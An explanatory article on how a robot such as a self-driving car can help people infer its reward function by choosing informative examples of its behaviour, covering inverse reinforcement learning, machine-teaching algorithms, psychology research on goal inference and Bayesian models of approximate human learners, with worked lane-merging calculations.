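# Teaching people a robot's reward function through examples of its behaviour

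## The problem: predicting a robot by knowing what it optimises

Many robots choose their movements by maximising a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour. People who ride in such a robot or work beside it see its movements but not the rule, so researchers are looking for ways to help them infer it. In the approach described here, the robot shows people a few well-chosen examples of its behaviour so that they can predict what it will do in situations they have not seen.

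The usual example is a passenger in a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly to make a right turn. Another car is already in the lane it has to enter, so the self-driving car brakes hard and merges behind. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that a passenger who knows the car puts safety well ahead of speed will expect the braking, but it may frighten a passenger who is new to the car.

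Besides feeling more comfortable, people who can anticipate a robot find it easier to coordinate with it. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, adds the example of a safety driver, who sits in an autonomous car ready to take over. The driver will fail to take control if they wrongly expect the car to cope with a dangerous situation, and will take control unnecessarily if they panic at a strange but safe manoeuvre.

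### The terms

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For a car, it might include position, heading, speed and steering angle. An *action* is what the robot does in a state, such as accelerating or turning the wheel. A *policy* maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An *environment* is one specific set-up in which the robot has to act, with particular lanes, a starting position, and another car at a given position and speed. A *trajectory* (written ξ) is the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through in one environment.

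In this line of work, the *reward function* scores trajectories using *features*, which are measurable properties of behaviour, such as how close the car comes to other cars, how sharply it accelerates, and how far it is from its goal. Each feature has a *weight*, a number that sets how much the feature counts in the total score. The symbol θ stands for a full set of weights, and θ* for the set the robot actually uses. An aggressive car and a defensive car can have the same features and differ only in θ. Huang and colleagues call a trajectory *optimal* if no other trajectory in the same environment would score higher under the robot's weights.

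### Why watching is slow

People get better at predicting a robot simply by being around it. Huang calls this passive familiarisation, and thinks a passenger might need hours or even days in an autonomous car to get an intuitive sense of how it drives. The danger is that the passenger understands the car poorly during that time.

Learning is slow because most driving situations don't show how the car weighs speed against distance from other cars. On an empty highway, the car keeps its lane and drives at the speed limit whichever it favours, because the two don't conflict there. A lane change into an empty lane is just as uninformative. A passenger could watch either for a week and still not know what the car will do when somebody is in the way. The passenger learns far more from seeing the car speed up and cut in front of another driver, since it could have kept a larger gap but accepted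 a smaller one to save time. Such scenes are rare in everyday driving, and the passenger can't choose when they occur.

In a factory, engineers can instead list every situation the robot will meet and tell the workers what it does in each. Nobody can write that list for city traffic or for the ways a crowd might arrange itself in a hotel lobby.

The reward function is of interest because its weights stay the same when the environment changes from one trip to the next. A passenger who understands that the car will give up a lot of speed to keep a little distance can make a reasonable guess about what it will do at a junction that is new to both of them. If the passenger remembers only that the car braked on a particular slip road, they have learned something about that slip road. Huang and colleagues want people to have a qualitative feel for the trade-offs, without having to write down the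 equation or even score a manoeuvre correctly.

This reasoning assumes that the robot maximises one fixed reward in every situation. That may not be true of a black-box policy, such as a trained neural network that people can run but not read. It also assumes that people use the trade-offs they have seen the robot make to predict what it will do in new cases. They might instead recall the most similar scene and expect the robot to repeat what it did there. Only experiments on people can test this second assumption.

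### Who infers what

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour maximises that function exactly or nearly. It reverses reinforcement learning, which derives behaviour from a reward. Huang and colleagues credit the formulation to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Usually the machine infers the reward function from a person's demonstration. For example, a person drives, and the machine looks for weights under which that driving would have been the best available.

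Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so that the robot acts and the person infers the reward. The robot already has θ*, whether engineers wrote the weights by hand or the robot learned them, but it doesn't know what the person will conclude from a given piece of behaviour. Because it has θ*, it can choose which behaviour to show the person as evidence.

*Algorithmic teaching*, or machine teaching, means using a model of how a learner learns to choose evidence for them. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review written for engineers, illustrate why the choice matters with the example of teaching the concept of even numbers by listing a few. The list 2, 2, 2 is correct but nearly useless, while 2, 4, 6 is much better. Similarly, showing people the robot driving on an empty highway gives them accurate but nearly useless evidence about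 its reward function.

Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes applied algorithmic teaching to reward functions in 2012, but their learner was a machine running IRL, which can do the inference exactly. People often cannot tell an optimal trajectory from one that is very slightly worse, so a robot teaching them needs a learner model that allows for rough judgement.

In this method, the robot chooses which environments to show people, but in each one it drives exactly according to its reward weights, without exaggerating its behaviour to teach them. Huang and colleagues imagine a training phase before regular use, in which the robot runs through its selected scenes. According to the thesis, this may have to happen in a simulator, because arranging the right traffic on a real road is seldom practical.

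### Do people read preferences off behaviour?

Showing people examples of a robot's behaviour can teach them its reward function only if they naturally look for motives behind movements. Psychologists have good evidence that they do, though most of it concerns motives simpler than a set of reward weights.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animations of an agent, described as an intelligent alien, crossing a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and viewers rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of a model that infers goals from paths by running planning in reverse. The model assumes that agents tend to take efficient paths to their goals, so it treats a path as evidence for any goal the path would reach efficiently.

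In two of that experiment's mazes, the agent took the same route around a wall. The wall was solid in the first maze, but in the second it had a gap that would have given the agent a short cut to goal B. While the agent was on its way round, viewers rated B a much less likely goal in the second maze than in the first, evidently because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. A robot that teaches by choosing environments depends on people taking the surroundings into account in this way when they interpret its movement.

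The best version of the model, which let the agent occasionally change its goal, correlated with the viewers' ratings at 0.97. A crude rule that used only the agent's latest movement correlated at 0.96, so the overall correlations barely distinguish the two. They differed mainly in trials where the last steps were ambiguous and only the earlier part of the path favoured one goal over another. In those trials, people used the whole path, as the planning model does.

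The third experiment comes closest to what a passenger has to do. Twenty-three participants watched up to four paths by the same agent and then judged which of two routes it would take from a starting point they had not seen it use. If the earlier paths had all bent through the same spot for no visible reason, people expected the agent to make the same detour from the new starting point. If a wall explained the bend, they expected it to go straight to the goal. Their judgements had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the predictions of a model that allowed only a single final goal, with no stops on the way. Baker and his co-authors had already argued in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) that an inferred goal lets an observer predict action in novel situations, and the participants in this experiment made such predictions.

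The better evidence that people infer trade-offs as well as goals is in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016), which proposes that people, from early childhood, assume others act to get the most reward for the least cost. In one of the paper's experiments, five-year-olds watched a puppet take crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet chose each equally often, the children said it preferred crackers, because they discounted the choice that distance could explain.

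In a companion experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and another liked both equally. The cookies sat on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb. They inferred a hidden quantity, the puppet's ability to climb, by weighing its preferences against the effort of reaching each snack, which is a simple form of IRL.

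Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say they are describing people's intuitive theory of action, not how people actually act. Economists have long known that people fail to maximise utility in many settings. This is less of a problem for predicting a robot that has an explicit reward function and a planner that maximises it, so the intuitive theory arguably fits such a robot better than it fits people.

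Ho and Griffiths report that later experiments with adults, children and infants have supported the general picture, but they also note that psychologists' models usually give the observer structured hypotheses, such as a few discrete objects somebody might want. Engineers' versions of IRL more often use weights on a list of continuous features. A passenger watching shapes move on a road has to judge how much distance this car will give up for how much speed. That is a good deal harder than working out whether somebody wants crackers or cookies, and the maze studies don't show that people can do it.

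### Legible motion, and the papers that followed

Roboticists had already made use of people's habit of inferring intentions. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. A motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the motion. The paper's experiments supported the claim that the two properties can conflict.

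When a robot arm reaches for one of two objects that stand side by side, the predictable reach is the efficient one, but for much of the way it may leave an onlooker unsure which object the arm is heading for. An illustration in Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* shows the legible alternative. The arm swings further to the right than it needs to early on, so the onlooker can see at once that it is going for the object on the right. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, capped how far the planner could exaggerate the motion. In their studies with novices, motions within the cap made the robot's intent easier to read, but motions beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

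Huang's thesis presents its framework as a generalisation of legibility, but the two differ in what they convey and how. Legible motion conveys a goal, such as which object the robot is reaching for. A passenger can learn little about a car's driving style from its goal. Two cars bound for the same exit can get there by cutting in or by hanging back, and the passenger needs to know which. A planner for legible motion also takes the environment as given and changes the trajectory, making it somewhat less efficient, whereas the method for communicating rewards keeps the trajectory optimal and varies the environment.

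Anca Dragan worked on both. She and her Berkeley colleagues Sandy Huang, David Held and Pieter Abbeel first presented the reward version at a 2016 workshop on interactive machine learning. The abstract, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, already contained the two ideas that shaped the later work: people's inference is noisy, and the examples should cover the different strategies the robot can use. The full conference paper, with experiments on people, followed at Robotics: Science and Systems in 2017. An extended journal version, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2019), appeared in *Autonomous Robots* that February. It proposed a stronger model of the human learner and examined what happens when the robot's assumptions about that learner are wrong. Huang's thesis, from that summer, includes this work as a chapter alongside related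 methods, including one for black-box policies.

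## What optimal behaviour reveals about a feature-based reward

Huang and colleagues write the robot's reward at each time step as a weighted sum of features, so they can work out exactly what a person could learn from each example. Each feature's value depends on the robot's state, its action and the next state. A trajectory's score is the sum of its rewards, with later steps counting slightly less.

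Since the weights never change along the way, one can add up the feature values first and apply the weights once, to the totals. If φ(ξ) stands for the list of totals along a trajectory ξ, its score is

θ·φ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

For the purpose of scoring, then, a manoeuvre with hundreds of positions and steering angles comes down to one number per feature.

### What one example rules out

If a person knows that the trajectory they saw was optimal, they know that no other trajectory in that environment would have scored higher. So for every alternative,

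θ·(φ(seen) − φ(alternative)) ≥ 0.

The feature totals are numbers, so the weights are the only unknowns in the inequality. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The inequality restricts the weights to one side of a flat boundary through the origin, a region called a *half-space*. Every alternative that the robot passed over gives another half-space, and the true weights lie somewhere in the region where they all overlap.

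Take a car with two features, closeness to another car and delay. Both count against a trajectory, so it is simpler to work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The car minimises

cost = r × closeness + 1 × delay,

where r is the extra delay the car will accept to avoid one unit of closeness. A low r makes for aggressive driving and a high r for defensive driving. In two scenes, the car can merge either ahead of another car or behind it:

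| Scene | Merging ahead (closeness, delay) | Merging behind (closeness, delay) | Merging ahead is optimal if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.5 | r is below 2/3 |
| B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 | r is below 1/7 |

In scene A, the penalty is 0.8r + 0.1 for merging ahead and 0.2r + 0.5 for merging behind. Merging ahead has the lower penalty when 0.6r is less than 0.4, or r is below 2/3. In scene B, merging behind adds only 0.1 of delay and avoids 0.7 of closeness, so merging ahead has the lower penalty only when r is below 1/7.

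Suppose a passenger thinks r could be 0.1, 0.4, 1 or 2, and the true value is 0.4. In scene A the car merges ahead because the cost is 0.42, compared with 0.58 for merging behind. This rules out 1 and 2, because a car with either value would have merged behind. In scene B the car merges behind because the cost is 0.28, compared with 0.46 for merging ahead. This rules out 0.1, leaving only 0.4.

When the lane is empty, closeness is zero whatever the car does, so r has no effect on the cost. The car takes the quickest way across for all four values of r, so this example rules out none of them.

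The passenger can identify a single value of r only because the list had just four. If r could be any positive number, the two merges would leave every value from 1/7 to 2/3 possible. To narrow that range, the passenger would have to see scenes whose break-even point falls inside it, so that some of the remaining values of r lead to merging ahead and others to merging behind.

The cost formula also assumes that closeness and delay both count against the car, but the two merges are enough to show this. Let θ₁ be the reward weight on closeness and θ₂ the weight on delay, with no assumption about their signs. Scene A then gives 0.6θ₁ − 0.4θ₂ ≥ 0, and scene B gives −0.7θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ ≥ 0. Scene A alone allows a positive θ₁, which would reward the car for getting close to others. Adding a quarter of the first inequality to the second gives −0.55θ₁ ≥ 0, so θ₁ can't be positive, and by the first inequality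 θ₂ can't be either.

A real car has many more than two options, since it can merge ahead with a gap of any size. Each size it could have chosen adds an inequality. If a higher r always makes a larger gap optimal, then each gap fits only one value of r, so a single merge determines r exactly. That calculation needs precise measurements of the gap and of every alternative, which a passenger doesn't have.

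### What behaviour can never reveal

Doubling every weight doubles the score of every trajectory and leaves their order unchanged. A car with weights of 0.4 on closeness and 1 on delay therefore drives exactly like one with weights of 4 and 10. An observer cannot tell the two apart, so the example could set the weight on delay to 1 without losing anything. Every boundary passes through the origin, so the half-spaces overlap in a cone that extends outwards without limit. Behaviour can reveal only the direction in which the true weights lie from the origin.

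The origin, where all the weights are zero, is also consistent with every example, because every trajectory then scores the same and all of them are optimal. The same is true of any reward that is constant across all states. Researchers in IRL usually cite Ng and Russell's 2000 paper for the general point that infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy.

Some differences in the ratio between weights also have no effect on optimal behaviour. Cars with r = 0.2 and r = 0.6 both merge ahead in scene A and behind in scene B. If the cars never met any other kind of scene, the difference in r would not matter. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) calls the set of all weights under which a given policy is optimal a *behavioural equivalence class*. Anyone whose estimate of the weights falls in the robot's class can, except where there are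 ties, predict the robot correctly without knowing its actual weights.

In their example, an agent must reach the top left corner of a six-cell grid with one grey cell and five white ones. The optimal policy avoids the grey cell, even from the top right corner, where this requires a detour. The policy's equivalence class contains the weights that give both colours negative rewards, with grey's negative enough to justify the detour. All demonstrations of this policy are optimal, but some reveal more about the weights. One from the top right corner is enough to narrow the possibilities to the equivalence class, while one from a different starting cell is also consistent with equal rewards for the two colours.

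Brown and Niekum define equivalence within one fixed world, but the passenger has to predict the robot's behaviour in varied situations. Someone who concludes that r = 0.6 when the true value is 0.4 will predict scenes A and B perfectly, but will be wrong at a junction whose break-even point is 0.5. The more varied the situations a robot will meet, the smaller the set of weights that predict its behaviour correctly in all of them. Training examples for a robot in city traffic therefore have to narrow the weights well beyond what is needed to reproduce the examples themselves.

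### Teaching an exact learner

An *exact learner* keeps every set of weights for which all the behaviour it has seen is optimal. Huang and colleagues assign the observed trajectory probability 1 under any candidate θ for which it is optimal, and probability 0 under the others. A learner that starts with equal belief in every candidate therefore has equal belief in those that remain. With the four values of r, belief in 0.4 starts at 1/4. It rises to 1/2 after scene A, which leaves only 0.1 and 0.4, and reaches 1 after scene B.

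Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, worked out how to choose demonstrations for such a learner. Their teacher knows the true weights and always demonstrates optimal behaviour, so its main decision is where to start each demonstration. To measure how much the learner still doesn't know, they limit each weight to a fixed range, so the region of possible weights has a finite volume. They then draw weights at random from this region and count how many are consistent with the demonstrations so far. Their *greedy* algorithm adds whichever demonstration shrinks the remaining volume most at each step, without planning further ahead.

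They tested the algorithm on small maps. In one task, a robot had to reach a star across two kinds of terrain with equal penalties, and the algorithm started its single demonstration at the far point from which both routes were equally long. When one terrain's penalty was made much larger, the starting point moved to where a short route over that terrain was nearly as good as a long route over the other. On a second map with two equally valuable goals, the best starting points lay near the middle. One demonstration wasn't enough there, because a robot might walk to one goal only because its reward penalises the other. In every task, the algorithm favoured demonstrations in which a small change in the weights would have changed the route.

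A simulated IRL learner needed far fewer demonstrations when their starting points were chosen rather than random. With random starting points, it needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well in the tasks on the first map, and about 8 times as many in those on the second. All the demonstrations were optimal, so the gain came entirely from choosing where they started.

People seldom find these starting points on their own. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 online participants to teach a simulated robot on the same maps, and only 5 of the 40 who received no advice chose an optimal set of demonstrations. The other 40 read a short explanation that a path is more informative when the alternatives are also good, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. The advice lowered the learner's average remaining uncertainty in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant in only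 one.

Cakmak and Lopes also give a guarantee for their greedy method. Each demonstration can only remove possible weights, and it never removes more later in the sequence than it would have earlier. For measures with these properties, a standard theorem guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best set of the same size would achieve. The paper applies this bound to the negative of the remaining volume, which can't be right because the greedy set would then have to beat the best one. The argument does support the bound for the volume removed, but the guarantee is modest. If the best set of demonstrations would eliminate 99% of the possible weights, the greedy set could still leave more than a third of them.

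### From volume to set cover

Brown and Niekum object that this method measures the wrong thing by measuring volume. A small volume of remaining weights doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the learner may still choose bad weights from within it. The method also needs a threshold for how small the volume must be, and the right threshold differs from task to task. Estimating volume by random sampling also becomes unreliable as the number of features grows.

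Ties between actions cause a subtler failure. Suppose two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both. The learner then knows that each is at least as good as the other, so the true weights must lie on the boundary where the two actions have equal value. This boundary has no volume, so the algorithm stops as if there were nothing left to teach. That may be nearly true with two features, because the boundary is a line and fixes the ratio of the weights, but with eight features a seven-dimensional space of possible weights remains.

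Their own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), aims directly at the boundaries of the robot's equivalence class. It relies on a result from Ng and Russell's paper that describes the class as an overlap of half-spaces. For each state, one compares the discounted feature totals that the robot would collect after its optimal action with those it would collect after any other action, assuming that it continues with its policy from there. Each comparison gives one half-space. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

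1. It computes the optimal policy from the true weights, along with the expected feature totals that follow each action in each state.
2. It lists all the half-spaces that define the equivalence class.
3. It discards the redundant ones. To test a half-space, it checks by linear programming whether the others already imply it.
4. From every possible starting state, it generates demonstrations of the policy and records which of the remaining half-spaces each one reveals.
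5. It picks the demonstration that reveals the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeats this until none are left.

The last step is a case of the *set cover problem* from computer science, which is to find the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Here the elements are half-spaces, and each demonstration is a set of them.

The merging scenes show what the third step contributes. Suppose the car also meets a scene in which merging ahead is optimal for any r below 0.9. Its behaviour there reveals that r is at most 0.9, which scene A already implies. The empty lane reveals only that delay counts against the car, which scenes A and B together already imply. The algorithm discards both of these constraints and shows scenes A and B to cover the two remaining boundaries, at 1/7 and 2/3.

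Brown and Niekum argue that once the learner's region matches the robot's equivalence class, any non-constant reward the learner picks from it will produce behaviour as good as the robot's. This can fail on the region's boundary, where a learner who settles on exactly r = 2/3 is indifferent in scene A and may merge behind. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* by requiring the demonstrated action to be strictly better than the others. Their learner is similar to the exact learner, but it learns to score actions directly instead of inferring a reward. It also scores with a weighted sum of features, and the geometry of half-spaces is the same.

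In one of their examples, a game board has six slots, each either empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The player must take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost one in a tie. Two of the 15,624 possible boards are enough to teach this rule to a learner whose features are the slot number and the number of edges. In the first, the best diamond is at the far left and one with a single edge fewer is at the far right. The player takes the left one, so the learner sees that one extra edge outweighs even the greatest possible difference in position. The second board contains a tie, which shows the learner that the player prefers the diamond further to the right when the edges are equal.

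#### How good is the greedy choice?

Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of demonstrations for their learner is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. This is why SCOT also chooses demonstrations greedily rather than finding the smallest set.

SCOT picks demonstrations greedily until they cover every half-space. The number it picks is known to be at most the smallest possible number times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the most half-spaces any one demonstration covers. Brown and Niekum instead state a factor of 1 − 1/e, but that factor applies to how much a greedy method covers with a fixed number of picks. If ten demonstrations could cover every half-space, the first ten greedy picks would cover at least 63% of them. Bharti and colleagues use a logarithmic bound for a setting where each demonstration is a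 single state, so their bound depends on the number of alternative actions. A long trajectory can cover many more half-spaces, which makes the bound looser. The worst case may be rare, though. In a family of test problems for which Bharti and colleagues knew the smallest set, the greedy version of their algorithm found it every time.

In Brown and Niekum's experiments, SCOT did much better than the volume method. They generated 20 random grid worlds, each with 81 cells and eight features, and let each method choose demonstrations of a single state and the action taken there. An IRL algorithm then learned a reward from the demonstrations, and they counted the states in which the resulting policy took a wrong action.

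| Method | Average number of demonstrations | States with a wrong action | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 31.4% | 568 seconds |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The volume method chose too few demonstrations. Taking a hundred times as many samples helped only somewhat and raised the computing time to almost three hours. The preprint, Brown and Niekum (2018), *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, includes two further comparisons. Twenty randomly chosen demonstrations left 10.6% of states with a wrong action. This was far worse than SCOT, which used slightly fewer demonstrations, but better than the volume method, which suggests that the volume method failed largely because it stopped too early. When SCOT kept the redundant half-spaces, it needed about 66 demonstrations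 instead of 16, with almost no gain in accuracy.

These results hold for learners that reject every reward under which another action would have been better than the demonstrated one. Brown and Niekum prove that three common IRL algorithms do this if they assume that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. People judge optimality only roughly, so examples that are just enough for an exact learner may leave a person uncertain about the reward.

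The exact learner may also draw fewer conclusions than a person would, because it ignores the fact that somebody selected the examples. A passenger who knows that the car chose scene A to teach might infer that a very aggressive car would have picked a tighter squeeze. Brown and Niekum built an IRL algorithm that applies this idea by favouring rewards for which the demonstrations would have been a good choice of teaching material. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned from SCOT's demonstrations faster than a standard algorithm did.

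### Is a weighted sum general enough?

Everything so far depends on the reward being a weighted sum of features. Huang and colleagues say this loses no generality, because the features can be arbitrarily complex. Cakmak and Lopes make the same claim, and Brown and Niekum call the assumption unrestrictive for similar reasons.

Any reward function, however complicated, can be written as a weighted sum of features by making the function itself the only feature, with a weight of 1. But then examples have nothing left to teach. The single weight sets only the overall scale, which a person can't infer from behaviour, and all the information they need to predict the robot is in the feature. Examples teach the weights, so they help only a person who already has the right features in mind.

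Suppose instead that the merging car's cost is 0.4 × closeness² + delay, so that near misses count heavily and moderate distances hardly matter. The car still merges ahead in scene A and behind in scene B. A passenger who assumes the cost uses plain closeness, with the same four candidates for r, again concludes that r = 0.4, and neither scene gives the passenger any evidence of the mistake.

The car reaches a third scene, in which merging ahead has a closeness of 0.4 and a delay of 0.1, and merging behind has a closeness of 0.1 and a delay of 0.2. With r = 0.4 and plain closeness, the penalty is 0.26 for merging ahead and 0.24 for merging behind, so the passenger expects the car to merge behind. With squared closeness, the penalties are 0.164 and 0.204, so the car merges ahead. Under plain closeness, a car would merge ahead only if r were below 1/3, so the passenger eliminates 0.4. Scene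 B has already eliminated 0.1, so an exact learner has no candidates left.

Engineers could give the robot a longer list of features in the hope that some combination matches what people have in mind. But each extra feature adds a weight to teach, and Brown and Niekum found that SCOT selected more demonstrations as the number of features increased. Huang and colleagues assume that the person already knows the relevant features, and leave to future work how a person and a robot might come to agree on them. The assumption is reasonable in a driving simulator with a few familiar features, such as distance and speed. It is harder to defend when a robot has learned its features from data, because even engineers may be unable to describe them.

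## How a person infers a reward from what they see

An exact learner either keeps a set of weights or discards it, but a passenger is more likely to conclude that the car is probably rather aggressive and almost certainly not timid. Huang and colleagues therefore model the learner as having a degree of belief in each set of weights, which shifts with each example.

Before the first example, the learner already has some belief in each possible set of weights. This is the *prior*, P(θ). A passenger who expects self-driving cars to be timid starts with more belief in high values of r, the extra delay a car will accept to avoid one unit of closeness. Each example then has a *likelihood*, P(ξ|θ), which is how probable the learner would find trajectory ξ if θ were the robot's weights. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the prior by the likelihoods:

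P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁|θ) × … × P(ξₙ|θ).

The sign ∝ means that the two sides are proportional. The learner turns the products into beliefs by dividing each one by their sum, so that the beliefs add up to 1. With continuous weights, the sum becomes an intractable integral, so Huang and colleagues sample candidate weights at random and sum over those instead.

The likelihoods can be multiplied because θ contains everything needed to work out how probable each trajectory is. Once the weights are given, the car's behaviour in one scene adds no information about its behaviour in another. The order of the examples therefore does not affect the final beliefs. This is a strong assumption about people, who may form an opinion early and stick to it.

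Machines that perform IRL can learn the same way. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. When a robot teaches a person, the likelihood is the difficult part because it has to describe how well that person judges what they see.

### Why people judge only roughly

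When a person teaches a robot arm by guiding it with their hands, the robot can record the position of every joint. But a passenger in a car can only see roughly how close the other car was and feel roughly how hard their own car braked.

Even with better eyesight, the passenger would have to work out, for every candidate set of weights, whether any other trajectory would have scored higher in order to apply the exact rule. Huang and colleagues expect people to do this only roughly.

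*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) is about human inference in general. In one study it discusses, people predicted everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to what Bayes' rule predicts from real baking times, but individual answers varied, and how often people gave each answer roughly matched its probability. Someone who had weighed all the possibilities would have given the best single answer every time. Vul and colleagues conclude that people often think of just one or a few possibilities, drawn in proportion to how probable they are, and answer from those.

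The same pattern appeared in an experiment on learning categories. Averaged over participants, the answers matched a Bayesian model that weighs every possible rule for sorting the items. But the individual answers of more than 100 people, who each sorted seven test items, were consistent with each person having adopted one or a few rules. Vul and colleagues argue that this can be sensible, because considering more possibilities takes time and often improves the decision very little.

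These tasks are good evidence that people's inference is approximate, but none of them involved judging a robot's trajectory. They don't show how a passenger's judgement goes wrong, so Huang and colleagues tried several possibilities.

### Five models of an approximate learner

In all of the models, the learner works out the trajectory ξ_θ that the robot would have taken under each candidate θ, then measures its distance d from the trajectory ξ that the robot actually took. The smaller the distance, the better θ explains what the learner saw. The models differ in how the learner measures the distance and uses it.

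Huang and colleagues consider two uses of the distance. With a *deterministic effect*, the learner rejects θ if the distance is above a tolerance τ and otherwise keeps it:

P(ξ|θ) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 if d > τ.

This describes a cautious person who crosses a possibility off the list only when it is clearly wrong. Everything left on the list keeps its share of belief. With a *probabilistic effect*, the learner never crosses anything off, but believes less in a candidate the further its trajectory is from the one they saw:

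P(ξ|θ) ∝ e^(−λd).

The number λ sets how quickly belief falls with distance. A learner with a large τ or a small λ is reluctant to rule out any candidate reward. Choosing the two numbers is part of designing the teaching.

There are three ways to measure the distance, and each stands for a different human limit:

| Distance | Formula for d | What the person finds hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | θ·φ(ξ_θ) − θ·φ(ξ) | Telling which of two trajectories scores higher under θ |
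| Euclidean | average over time of the straight-line distance between the robot's states in ξ_θ and ξ | Telling apart trajectories that look similar |
| Strategy | 0 if ξ_θ and ξ follow the same strategy, ∞ if they don't | Telling apart trajectories of the same qualitative type |

The reward distance is how much lower the robot's trajectory scores under the weights θ than ξ_θ, the trajectory that scores highest under θ. It therefore can't be negative. A person limited in this way may see the whole manoeuvre clearly but be unsure whether another would have scored higher under θ.

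The Euclidean distance compares positions and ignores scores. If two trajectories put the car 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres apart at four successive moments, the distance between them is the average, 1.5 metres. If τ is 2 metres, that distance is too small for the learner to reject anything. Huang justifies the measure with psychological research in which straight-line distance roughly matched how similar people found two things when the dimensions were hard to judge separately, as left–right and forward–back position are. In the driving simulator, the comparison uses the car's location on the road. Trajectories of different lengths would first have to be aligned in time.

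Under the strategy distance, all merges ahead of another car count as the same, regardless of the gap, and so do all merges behind it. This measure is coarser than the Euclidean distance. Two cars that both merge behind may leave very different impressions if one of them nearly touches the bumper of the car in front.

Two effects and three distances make six combinations but only five different models, because the two learners that use a strategy distance are the same. A strategy distance is always 0 or ∞. At 0, the learner with a deterministic effect keeps θ, and the learner with a probabilistic effect gives it a likelihood of e⁰ = 1. At ∞, the first learner rejects θ and the second gives it a likelihood of 0. The values of τ and λ make no difference.

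The exact learner is the deterministic learner with reward distance and τ = 0, who keeps θ only if the observed trajectory scores as high as the best one under θ. Euclidean distance with τ = 0 doesn't give the exact learner, because two different trajectories can be equally good under θ, and the learner would reject θ if the robot took a different one from the one the learner expected. The probabilistic learner with reward distance also approaches the exact learner as λ grows, because even a tiny distance then makes the likelihood almost 0.

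### The two merges, judged roughly

In scene A, the car with r = 0.4 merges ahead of the other car, and in scene B it merges behind. An exact learner who thinks r could be 0.1, 0.4, 1 or 2 needs only these two examples to identify r. Another learner uses reward distance with a probabilistic effect and λ = 5, and starts with equal belief in all four values.

If r were 1, merging ahead in scene A would have a cost of 0.9 and merging behind a cost of 0.7. The distance would be 0.2, and the likelihood e^(−5 × 0.2), or about 0.37. If r were 2, the distance would be 0.8 and the likelihood about 0.02. In scene B, a car with r = 0.1 should have merged ahead, at a cost of 0.19, but merging behind has a cost of only 0.22, so the distance is 0.03 and the likelihood is still 0.86. All the other distances are zero, so their likelihoods are 1.

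| r | Distance in scene A | Distance in scene B | Belief after A | Belief after A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The learner is now almost sure that r isn't 2, but only slightly favours the true value over 0.1. A learner with a deterministic effect and τ = 0.25 does no better, because it rejects 2 after scene A and nothing after scene B, and ends with a belief of one third in each of the three remaining values.

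How much this matters depends on where the car goes next. At a junction where merging ahead is optimal if r is below 0.5, the car will merge ahead, and the learner with λ = 5 gives this a probability of 0.83. At a junction where merging ahead is optimal only if r is below 0.3, the car will merge behind, and the learner gives this a probability of only 0.62. If passengers think as Vul and colleagues suggest, each of them may have a single value of r in mind. At the second junction, about 62 in every 100 would then expect the car to merge behind, and the other 38 would expect it to merge ahead. As a group they would look like one well-calibrated Bayesian learner, even though many of them would be quite wrong.

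The prior also keeps its influence for longer. An exact learner ends up certain that r = 0.4 whatever their prior, unless it ruled that value out. Suppose the learner with λ = 5 expects a timid car and starts with beliefs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the four values of r, from lowest to highest. After both scenes, their belief in r = 0.4 is 0.50, but the runner-up is now r = 1, with 0.27.

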